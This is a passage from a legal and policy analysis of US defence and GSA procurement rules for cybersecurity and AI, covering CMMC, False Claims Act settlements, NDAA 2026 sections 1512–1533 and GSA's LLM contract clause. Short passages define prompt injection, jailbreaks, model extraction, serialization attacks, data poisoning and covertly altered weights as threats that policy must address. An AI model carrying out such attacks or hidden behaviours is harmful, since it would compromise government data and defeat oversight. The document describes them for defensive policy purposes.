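Contractors complain most about the cost. The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In its 2024 programme rule, the Defense Department estimated about $105,000 for a small firm's outside assessment and yearly affirmations. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because 252.204-7012 had obliged contractors to meet them since the end of 2017. Much of the gap probably comes from what each estimate counts. The department's reasoning was legally sound, but a firm that had never met the requirements now had to pay both to meet them and to be assessed.

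By July 2026 the department had largely come to agree with the contractors. Its CIO, Kirsten Davies, said that current and planned requirements were creating "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half supported the pause. Davies also said that cybersecurity remained critical, particularly given advanced AI threats, and that the scheme should rely less on assessments at a single point in time.

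The other complaint is that contractors cannot always tell which information they have to protect. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, describes persistent uncertainty about this and about who has to identify the information. Agencies mark controlled information inconsistently, and the clause also covers information that the contractor develops itself, which the government may never have marked. A company that reads the definition broadly pays to secure systems that may not need it, but a narrow reading risks a breach of contract.

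The department says it is considering the marking problem. The suspension does not fix that problem, because the definitions and the 110 requirements have not changed, but it does remove the outside check on whether a company has understood them correctly.

### Enforcement through the False Claims Act

With outside certification suspended, the government relies more on the threat of punishment for false scores. The False Claims Act provides for triple damages and penalties, and it lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. This matters for cybersecurity because a company's technical staff are often the first to know that its score is wrong.

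In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million. The company had reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It had also used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the FedRAMP Moderate requirements. The whistleblower received $851,000.

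Logzone, another contractor, settled in June 2026 for roughly $500,000. According to Washington Technology, the company had given itself a nearly perfect score, and a Defense Department audit found the score wildly inaccurate.

These settlements show that a false self-assessment can be expensive, but not how often one goes unpunished. The government had an audit in Logzone's case and a whistleblower in MORSECORP's, and most self-assessments get neither.

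Settlements also leave the hardest legal issue untested. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement can create liability only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. If officials keep paying after they learn that a contractor has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A contractor could argue that the CMMC suspension shows the department does not care much about these rules. The department would answer that it suspended the outside assessments but explicitly kept the requirements in force.

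The Act works reasonably well here because SP 800-171 requires contractors to make specific statements that an auditor can check, such as whether they use multifactor authentication. A developer's statement that its model "does not provide meaningful uplift" to an attacker would be much harder to prove false, let alone knowingly false. Prosecutors could more easily build a case if an AI clause required the seller to state which tests it ran, on which version, and with what result.

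### What a contract has to say

A contract binds a contractor to an outside standard only if it incorporates that standard. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals over federal contracts, held that a contract must identify the outside document precisely and make clear that it is adopting the document's terms. Mentioning a document as relevant background is not enough. The court did not require specific wording.

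Clause 252.204-7012 passes this test easily. It gives the publication's number, title and web address, and it states that the contractor's system "shall be subject to" the requirements. A clause requiring an AI company to "take account of NIST guidance" would probably fail, because NIST publishes many guidance documents and a company can take account of one without complying with it.

Precise references have to be updated when the rules they cite are renumbered. The FAR overhaul changed the number of the clause containing the 15 basic safeguards from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93, as the law firm MSLaw points out, but the department's July 2026 CMMC procedures still cite the old number. The clause kept its title, so a court could easily tell which clause the department meant. A contract that gave only an outdated number would be more open to dispute.

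Under the Christian doctrine, a clause can bind a contractor even if it is missing from the contract. The doctrine is named after *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, in which a contractor sought the profits it would have made on a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, that the Army had cancelled. Regulations required a clause that let the government end the contract for its own convenience without paying lost profits. The contract had no such clause, but the court treated it as if it did.

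Later decisions have kept the doctrine fairly narrow. It applies only if regulations make the clause mandatory and the clause expresses a significant or deeply ingrained strand of procurement policy. In *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), the Federal Circuit applied the doctrine to clauses requiring a builder to post bonds, even though the Army had written the contracts as commercial purchases.

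It is uncertain whether 252.204-7012 qualifies. The regulations make it mandatory for most defence contracts, and protecting military information is plainly an important policy. But the clause is much newer than those courts have usually read into contracts, it has a large exemption, and the department keeps altering it by deviation. A new clause on AI capabilities would be even less likely to qualify. The doctrine also adds missing clauses only to contracts with the government, so it is little help against a subcontractor whose prime contractor forgot to pass the clause down. An agency that cares about a requirement should make sure the signed contract includes it.

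### Fixed and moving references

The codified version of 252.204-7012 names SP 800-171 without a revision number. It applies the version "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", unless the contracting officer authorises another. On the natural reading, each new contract adopts the latest edition, and later revisions do not apply to that contract.

This caused trouble in 2024, when NIST was about to publish Revision 3. The new edition reorganised the requirements and left agencies to set many values, such as how long a system may sit idle before it locks. Every solicitation issued after publication would have required Revision 3, while contractors were still preparing for CMMC assessments against Revision 2.

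On May 2, 2024, the Defense Department issued a class deviation that fixed the requirement at Revision 2, according to Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024). The stated purpose was to give industry time for "a more deliberate transition", according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Department of Defense Issues Class Deviation Delaying Application of NIST SP 800-171*. NIST released Revision 3 on May 14. Lockheed Martin told its suppliers in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* that they could stay focused on Revision 2 for the time being.

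The July 2026 version of the clause names Revision 2 but keeps the old words "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued" straight after it. Read literally, the clause requires an edition that has been superseded and is also in effect. The sensible reading is that Revision 2 applies, since the department plainly meant to name it, but a lawyer could use the leftover words to dispute that.

CMMC is tied more firmly to Revision 2. Its programme rule in the Code of Federal Regulations incorporates that edition by reference, and under the Federal Register's rules, such a reference does not cover later editions. The department would have to amend the rule to move CMMC to Revision 3.

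A reference to a fixed edition of a standard lets a company know what it is agreeing to and price the work accordingly, but the standard becomes outdated. Contractors in late 2026 are securing their networks to a 2020 list, and the government has to act to update it. A reference that follows later editions avoids this, but it lets an outside body change the company's duties and costs after the company has signed.

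The choice would be harder for AI. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, as some of OpenAI's biology tests have, so a clause that fixed a list of tests in 2025 might now require results that are almost useless to the agency. A clause that referred to "current" tests would stay up to date, but a developer could reasonably refuse to sign it without knowing what future tests would require. One workable compromise would be to fix an edition at signing and give the seller a set period after notice to adopt a new one, with a right to renegotiate the price.

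### Commercial sellers

Contracting officers include clause 252.204-7012 in commercial purchases, despite the FAR's preference for few special clauses, because the DFARS specifically directs them to. No such instruction exists for a clause requiring disclosure of dangerous capabilities, so an officer would normally need a waiver to add one.

The DFARS exempts contracts that are solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. The department wrote this exemption into its final rule in the Federal Register (2016). An off-the-shelf item is one that the seller sells to the public in substantial quantities and offers to the government in the same form. If the same contract also pays the seller to build a custom version, the exemption no longer applies.

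Commercial vendors also have their own licence terms. Under the FAR, the government's policy is to buy commercial software under the licence that the vendor customarily offers the public, as long as the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. In a 2018 decision on translation software sold by the company CiyaSoft, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals held that a vendor's customary licence could bind the Army even though Army officials had neither negotiated nor seen the terms before delivery. Some terms are still unenforceable, such as one that makes the government cover a vendor's losses without a cap, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

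A vendor's licence can also conflict with a government clause. The codified standard terms for commercial contracts, FAR 52.212-4, rank the vendor's software licence below the clauses that implement statutes and executive orders but above several of the government's other standard paragraphs. A clause from an agency supplement may rank equally with the licence, so a careful contracting officer specifies which one prevails, as GSA does in its AI clause.

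The same standard terms allow changes to a commercial contract only if both parties agree in writing. In many other contracts, the government can order certain changes on its own and pay for them afterwards. If an agency buys a model on commercial terms with a fixed security standard, it generally cannot impose a newer standard during the contract unless the seller agrees.

Other transaction agreements do not include 252.204-7012 by default, and no regulation requires them to, so the clause cannot be read into them under the Christian doctrine. Some agreements evidently include such requirements, because under the CMMC suspension, agreements officers, who sign the agreements, must remove outside certification from existing ones.

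### Would the clause cover an AI model?

If a defence office buys access to a model through an ordinary chat page or programming interface, whether the contract contains 252.204-7012 depends first on the off-the-shelf exemption. The FAR defines an off-the-shelf item as an item of supply, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers and sells access is arguably providing a service. In that case, the exemption would not apply and the contract would include the clause. A version built specially for government customers would probably fall outside the exemption either way.

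Even when the contract includes the clause, its security duties apply only to systems that handle covered defence information. Whether those duties apply to an AI model therefore depends on what people type into it and who runs it.

| Use | Likely result under the defence rules |
|---|---|
| Defence staff ask a chatbot about public information | No system holds covered information, so the security duties do not apply |
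| The department buys a hosted model to process controlled information | The separate cloud clause applies if the company runs the service on the government's behalf |
| A defence contractor sends controlled information to a developer's interface | The contractor must make sure the developer meets the FedRAMP Moderate requirements and the incident duties |
| A defence contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers with controlled information | SP 800-171 applies to those servers |
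| The model runs on a classified network | The clause does not apply, because it covers only unclassified systems; separate rules protect classified information |

The boundaries are easy to cross by accident. If a defence employee pastes a controlled drawing into a chatbot that the department bought for routine office work, the developer has arguably received covered information in performing its contract, and its servers may become a covered system. To avoid this, the developer needs a contract term that forbids such uploads and preferably a technical control that blocks them, both of which the department also has reason to want.

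The gap is wider for model weights. The clause protects information connected with a particular defence contract, which usually excludes the weights of a general commercial model, although it might cover a model trained on controlled data under a defence contract. If a thief copied weights from a research cluster that held no defence information, the developer normally wouldn't have to report the theft to the department under the clause's 72-hour rule. The clause also doesn't require developers to report a model's capabilities, because it covers only the security of systems and information. Congress has since ordered the department to extend its cybersecurity rules to AI, including model weights (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026).

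## The 2025 defence law that orders an AI security framework

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems the department acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft already contained a version of the section in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Congress charts diverging paths on AI in FY 2026 defense bills*. Contractors have no obligations under section 1513 until officials have written both the framework and a contract rule, and a signed contract includes that rule.

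### Which systems and companies it covers

The department's existing cybersecurity clause protects information tied to a defence contract, so it usually doesn't cover a commercial model's weights. Section 1513 covers the AI system and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, development data, details of the methods and algorithms, and software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness. If the department buys a model, the section therefore arguably covers the copy on the developer's research cluster, even if that cluster has never held defence information.

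The word "acquired" limits the section's scope. A developer could argue that when the department pays for access over the internet, it acquires a service and not the system. That argument is weak because Congress expressly included companies that store or host AI, but the contract rule should still settle the question. On any reading, the section excludes a model the department has not bought, even if it is the developer's most capable model and the one a thief would most want.

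Congress defined a "covered entity" as one that has "a contract or other agreement" with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts a covered system. "Other agreement" most naturally includes other transaction agreements, which do not contain DFARS clauses by default. But the Secretary may "take other similar action" instead of amending the DFARS, so he could tell agreements officers to include the requirements in those agreements.

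Unlike the cybersecurity clause, section 1513 contains no exemption for off-the-shelf items. It also refers to the risks of "using commercial software", so Congress evidently expected the requirements to apply to commercial models. The officials who draft the contract rule could still try to add an exemption.

### What the framework must contain

The framework must address workforce risks, including insiders who might steal or sabotage a system, and the training staff need to recognise attacks on AI. It must also cover supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning. In data poisoning, as Crowell & Moring explain, attackers contaminate training data so that the model misclassifies information, gives biased answers or contains a hidden weakness. The other required subjects are deliberate tampering, theft or accidental exposure of systems and data, and day-to-day security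 management, including continuous monitoring and incident reports. Officials must also evaluate commercial products that monitor AI systems.

The incident procedures could make the biggest practical difference for model weights, because they could require developers to report thefts that the existing clause does not cover. But Congress left officials to decide what counts as an incident, who receives the report and how quickly the developer must send it.

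"To the maximum extent feasible", officials must draw on documents such as NIST's Special Publication 800 series, which includes SP 800-171, and build the framework as an extension of existing defence schemes, including CMMC. Contractors already know these documents, and assessors know how to check compliance with them. But SP 800-171 lists ways to keep controlled information confidential, and it would need additions to cover poisoned training data or secretly altered models. The department has done some of this work for its own systems in DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, which helps the officials responsible for AI systems adapt security controls to them, from acquisition to disposal.

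Section 6601 of the same law could supply material on theft, because it requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the NSA will share the guidance with companies and researchers at unclassified and classified levels. The Defense Department could make it binding by citing it in contracts, as it did with SP 800-171.

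### The strictest tier

Congress wanted more protection for the AI systems that skilled attackers are most likely to target. The framework must give priority to "the most highly capable" systems. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which include classified networks and military command systems.

For a frontier developer, this could be the most expensive part of the law. Its researchers may need to copy, modify and test weights across large computing clusters, and controls designed for a classified network would hinder this work. Because the law uses the word "similar", the department could accept cheaper controls. Congress also told officials to design the extra requirements for all the department's software where feasible, with special components for highly capable AI if necessary. That might avoid a separate rulebook, but general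 software rules could easily omit protections specific to weights.

Congress did not define "highly capable". It set no benchmark score or amount of computing power above which the strictest rules apply. Which models those rules cover depends on risk assessments and threat reports. A fixed threshold would probably have gone out of date quickly, but without one, a developer can't tell from the statute whether its model belongs in the top tier.

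### Security against speed

When officials turn the framework into contract requirements, they must consider the costs and benefits to the department, to national security and to the country's "technological leadership". In particular, they must weigh any slowing of AI development and deployment against the reduction in security risks. As far as practicable, they must also fit the requirements to each company's work, so a firm that only stores a model should have different duties from one that trains it. Where feasible, the rules should let officials openly compare different mixes of cost and protection.

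These instructions are sensible, but they do not specify how much delay is worth accepting to make a theft less likely, so two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The balancing applies to the contract requirements and not directly to the framework, so the department could publish a demanding framework and then require less of many contractors.

The department's leaders have made clear that they favour speed. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 9, 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins", as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*. They expect that Congress will have to press the department to take security seriously. The memo also contains a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, which Courtney discusses alongside the law's binding security duties in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. If the department aims to give staff the newest models within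 a month of release, it will not keep a three-month security review for long.

Security may fare better than other safeguards. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that Hegseth included secure use in his definition of "responsible AI", and writes that Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree on cybersecurity. But the same strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI adoption, and contractors could try to describe an expensive security requirement as a barrier.

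### Who writes the framework and what Congress hears

Section 1513 makes the Secretary responsible for the framework but does not name an office to lead the work. The chief information officer (CIO) is the obvious candidate, since that office oversees CMMC. The Secretary must "seek to collaborate" with industry and academia through a new or existing public-private partnership. Developers know their own systems best, but they would be helping to write rules that they will have to pay to meet. The law does not specify who must take part or require officials to adopt anyone's advice.

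This consultation duty applies to the framework. The public would normally get a separate chance to comment on a formal amendment to the DFARS, but a class deviation could take effect before that happened.

The framework must include an implementation plan with timelines, milestones, funding and measures of progress. Congress required only one report on section 1513, a status update to the defence committees within 180 days, due by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring note that neither the framework nor the contract requirements have a deadline. They compare the framework with CMMC, which began with a provision in the defence law for fiscal year 2020 and took effect only in late 2025. At that pace, the AI requirements would start to reach contractors around the end of 2031.

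### The department's own AI policy

Section 1512 deals with the department's own security. By June 16, 2026, the Secretary had to develop and implement a department-wide policy for securing AI, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address attacks that ordinary network security may miss:

- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read;
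- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- model extraction, in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers;
- serialization attacks, which put malicious code in the file that stores a model.

The framework must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, so that the systems resist corruption and unauthorised changes. These tests would show whether an attacker can manipulate a model, which is a separate question from whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

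The Secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the two armed services committees by August 31. The report had to identify gaps, assess the risks from AI software that staff use with or without permission, and request any further powers the department needs. Contractors have no direct duties under section 1512, although officials may later put parts of the policy into contracts.

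### A team to assess models

Section 1533 comes closest to requiring information about what a model can do. It requires a team from across the department, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing models. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (AGORA, 2025) requires the framework to include performance standards, test procedures, ethical principles, security requirements and documentation of how developers built their models. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models that the department is considering buying.

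"Performance" mainly means how well a model does its intended job, and the team must set the level of assessment according to the risk of each use. Congress did not require tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the team could add them because it may include any other element it considers appropriate. It must also set procedures for using other executive agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's tests. Section 1533 does not directly require developers to hand anything over, but its documentation requirement could lead to capability disclosure if the team asks for test results and contracting officers make them a condition of purchase.

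The department must assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028. A major system has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports military operations or other departmental functions, and affects an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. The definition excludes systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A system that gives 50 cyber specialists access to a model's most dangerous functions would fall below the threshold, while a chatbot that helps thousands of staff write memos could be above it.

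They also criticise the timetable, since developers will release many new models before the first assessments are due. A slow framework may still be better than a hurried one that officials have to replace, but the department will be buying models in the meantime. Some analysts have separately worried that the department's realignment of its Chief Digital and AI Officer could signal less focus on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

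### Exclusion by origin

Congress took the opposite approach in section 1532, which bans AI based on who made it. The Secretary had 30 days from enactment to require the removal of AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from entities that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. Contractors may not use any of this AI to perform a defence contract. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and other critical work. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* traces this approach to a 2018 defence law that banned telecommunications equipment from companies such as Huawei.

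The statute, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, requires the Secretary only to "consider" guidance excluding AI from companies that the ban doesn't already cover but that have links to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If he issues such guidance, contractors must follow it too. WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) both describe the ban too broadly, as covering AI from those countries generally.

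Officials can apply a ban of this kind quickly because they only have to know who developed the model. Congress could therefore write the prohibition on contractors into the statute without waiting for a framework. But officials learn nothing about a model's abilities from such a ban, and it doesn't protect the weights of the American models that the department continues to buy. It is also hard to apply to some products, such as one that an American company builds by modifying one of DeepSeek's downloadable models.

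### What had appeared by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the department appears not to have published the section 1513 framework, the section 1512 policy or either of the documents it had to give Congress under those sections. Congress did not require it to publish any of them, so the committees may have received material that the public has not seen. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, notes that the June deadline for the status update has passed but does not say whether the department met it.

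| Section | What it concerns | What officials owed or still owe | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security of the department's own AI | Policy by June 16, 2026; report by August 31, 2026 | Both past due dates; neither apparently public |
| 1513 | Security of AI that contractors develop, deploy, store or host | Status update by June 16, 2026; framework and contract rule with no deadline | Update past its due date; nothing apparently public |
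| 1532 | Exclusion of DeepSeek and High Flyer | Removal and contractor ban within 30 days of enactment | Statutory ban in force |
| 1533 | Assessment of models | Team by June 1, 2026; leads for particular areas by January 1, 2027; framework by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 | Only the team and the briefing on it were due |

The section 1513 framework has no deadline, so it is not late. The section 1512 policy had to be in effect by June 16, so it is more than five months overdue if it does not exist. Section 1533 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, but those briefings need not be public either.

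Meanwhile, the department has weakened CMMC, the scheme that Congress told it to build on. In July it suspended CMMC's outside assessments, leaving contractors with self-assessments and some government-led evaluations. The DoD CIO tied the accompanying review to Hegseth's goals of faster acquisition and lower barriers for smaller companies. Officials can still extend CMMC to AI, but for now developers would mostly certify for themselves how well they protect their model weights. According to DefenseScoop, the review's task force includes leaders from acquisition, intelligence and the CIO's office, along with the White House and the Small Business Administration. DefenseScoop's list does not include the Chief Digital and AI Officer, even though that officer leads the assessment of models.

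The bills for the next defence law do not clear this up. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* reuses section numbers 1512 and 1513 for different subjects. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would order separate security standards for AI agents.

### What the framework would reveal about a model

A developer could meet every requirement of a section 1513 framework without telling the department anything about its model's dangerous capabilities. It could show that it screens its staff, encrypts its weights and monitors its networks without disclosing whether the model can write a working attack on a browser. The section lists evaluation software among the components a contractor must protect, but it gives the department no right to see the results.

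The framework nevertheless depends on knowing what models can do. Security must be proportional to the harm that could follow if someone stole or tampered with the system, and officials cannot judge that harm without knowing what a thief could do with the model. They also need to know which models are "highly capable" before they can apply the strictest tier. Public system cards contain some of this information, but a company that grades its own model might save a lot of money by keeping it out of the top tier.

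Officials could close this gap in the contract rule by requiring developers to submit the information the department needs to assign a security level. This would include test results, the test conditions and the scores of a version of the model without safeguards. The requirement would serve the purpose of section 1513 and be easier to defend than a general demand for disclosure. The department could also use results from CAISI or the section 1533 team, but that team's framework may not exist until June 2027.

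### Models that arrive through a reseller

Under section 1513, a company is a covered entity only if it does work under its own agreement with the department. The section does not mention subcontractors or resellers. This creates a problem when the department buys models through resellers or cloud companies.

| How the model reaches the department | Likely covered entity on a literal reading |
|---|---|
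| The developer signs an agreement and hosts the model | The developer |
| A cloud company signs and runs the model on its own servers | The cloud company, but not the developer |
| A software contractor builds the model into its own product | The contractor, but not the developer |
| A reseller signs and the developer hosts the model | Possibly neither company |

In the last case, the developer hosts the model but has no agreement with the department. The reseller has an agreement, but it might not develop, deploy, store or host anything. Officials could argue that a reseller "deploys" a model by setting up accounts for defence staff, but the security duties would then fall on a company that has no access to the weights.

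When a cloud company hosts the model, much the same security gap remains, because the company can protect only the copy on its own servers and not those on the developer's research clusters.

A flow-down clause is the usual remedy, but officials would have to decide whether they can extend the duties beyond the "covered entities" that Congress named. Another section of the same law also limits flow-downs in commercial contracts. Officials could instead copy the cybersecurity clause's rule for outside cloud providers and make the company that signs the contract responsible for using only developers that meet the framework. A large cloud company might persuade a developer to meet the framework and accept inspections, but a small reseller would have little to bargain with except the defence sales.

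## The GSA contract clause for large language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) already has an AI contract clause in force, while the Defense Department has no deadline for the AI security framework that Congress ordered. Clause 552.239-7001 of the GSA's purchasing regulation, the GSAR, covers large language models (LLMs), which answer users' prompts in ordinary language. Vendors must report certain changes to a model within seven days and must let the government test it. The clause is mainly about protecting government data, but it also implements a White House policy on political bias, and that policy explains much of what vendors must disclose.

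### The bias memorandum behind the clause

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and it must be politically neutral. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gives instructions for turning these principles into contract terms.

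The memorandum has applied to new solicitations since December 11, 2025. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB renews it, but terms a vendor has already signed would remain in effect.

Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
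- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks, safeguards and test scores;
- guides and tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model. At this enhanced level, the vendor may have to describe training that affects accuracy, the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and its results on tests of bias and honesty. The agency can also ask about training done abroad and changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulation. A vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose the filters and instructions it added.

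None of these items is a test of dangerous capability. The request about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, concerns bias. OMB wants extra requests to focus on the two principles, so an agency that wanted test results on biological weapons would need another basis for asking. The agency may get such results anyway, because system cards for leading models usually include them. But a vendor could still satisfy M-26-04 with a system card that didn't cover cyberattack capability.

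OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. It acknowledges that a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism applies equally to testing for dangerous capabilities, since developers also choose and run most of those tests.

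The memorandum covers the military departments. It exempts national security systems, but OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those systems as far as practicable. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the policy in October 2026, about seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing procedures.

OMB tells agencies to state in the contract that these requirements are material to eligibility and payment. That wording is meant to support termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It could also help the government in a False Claims Act case, but it would not decide the case by itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not automatically make it material.

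### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA released a full draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. The law firm Sheppard Mullin notes in *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) that GSA used the comment process for updating its schedule contracts instead of formal rulemaking. Vendors with schedule contracts would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose access to the schedule, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

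After strong objections, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause. On June 17 it published a heavily revised text in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. Two law firm alerts, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), describe the changes from the March draft.

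GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. On September 28, it added the final text of the clause to RGO-2026-01, its memo of class deviations. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from October 19 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA also planned to add it to the schedule contracts in a November 6 update (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

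| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 revision | October 19 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, unless incidental or part of a common commercial product | LLMs that process government data and are a material feature of the purchase, including document tools |
| Permitted use | "any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of the contract | No reported return to the March wording |
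| Vendor's own terms | The clause overrides them | The clause overrides them | The clause overrides them, including click-through terms |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control rules remain, with an exception for open-source parts and fully open models |
| Reports within 72 hours | Security incidents | Security incidents and suppliers' known breaches of the clause | Material violations of the clause; no reported change on security incidents |
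| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Government tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but officials must explain a finding of bias that they act on | The government may still use its own benchmarks |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate flow-down terms for four roles | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
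| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | 25 percent of the affected order |

Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, expected the clause to apply across GSA's government-wide contracts, which other agencies use to place orders. If the underlying contract contains the clause, an agency in FEMA's position, with little say over the terms of its order, gets the notice and testing rights without negotiating for them.

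### Refusals and the vendor's own rules

In March GSA proposed that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce an output because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The vendor would presumably have had to switch off filters separate from the model and stop enforcing its usage rules, even for an office assistant whose users had no need for working attack code. It would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights. Like the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" raised the question of whether a developer may limit lawful government uses of its model.

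Lawyers disagree about whether the June revision kept the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) report that GSA removed it, while Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions GSA kept. Removal fits better with the rest of the June text, which limited the licence to the model's commercially available features, because a vendor's standard safeguards are part of the product it sells commercially.

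The final clause overrides any vendor policies and terms of service that conflict with it, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or visiting a website. This avoids much of the uncertainty about whether a commercial software licence or an agency's own clause takes precedence. Usage rules that do not conflict with the clause remain in place. A vendor could probably still forbid government users to design weapons with its model, but it could not rely on its terms of service to train on their prompts.

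### Foreign components and open models

The March ban on foreign AI covered any component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. Read literally, it would have excluded an American model that used an open-source library written in Europe. In June GSA switched to a test of control. The company behind the model should be incorporated in the United States and subject to US law, and no foreign government should be able to compel it to disclose government data. Incidental foreign components were acceptable if they did not introduce a security risk or foreign control.

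That still worried companies that use or publish downloadable models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the potential exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will (2026)). The Professional Services Council, a trade association for federal contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers that publish their weights (PSC (2026)). A company that posts a model online for anyone to download may have no contract with the vendor that uses it, and therefore no agreement that could include these duties.

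GSA responded by distinguishing two kinds of open model. A "Fully Open Model" makes its architecture, weights, code and data available for public inspection. An "Open-Weight Model" publishes its weights but not the code and data used to train it. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down for fully open models or open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

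Security is one reason to treat models with published training data and code differently from those released as weights alone. GSA had asked commenters about the risk that someone under foreign control could covertly change a model and so affect government data or decisions. Outsiders can search published training data and code for signs of tampering, but a hidden behaviour is very hard to find in weights alone, which are a long list of numbers. However, few leading models come with published training data, so the exception will help few vendors that want a highly capable model.

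### Which data and weights the clause protects

The government owns the prompts its staff enter, the answers they receive and any custom development it pays for. Under the drafts, vendors could not use government data to train or improve models. The June text also required automated controls to prevent vendors' staff from seeing the content.

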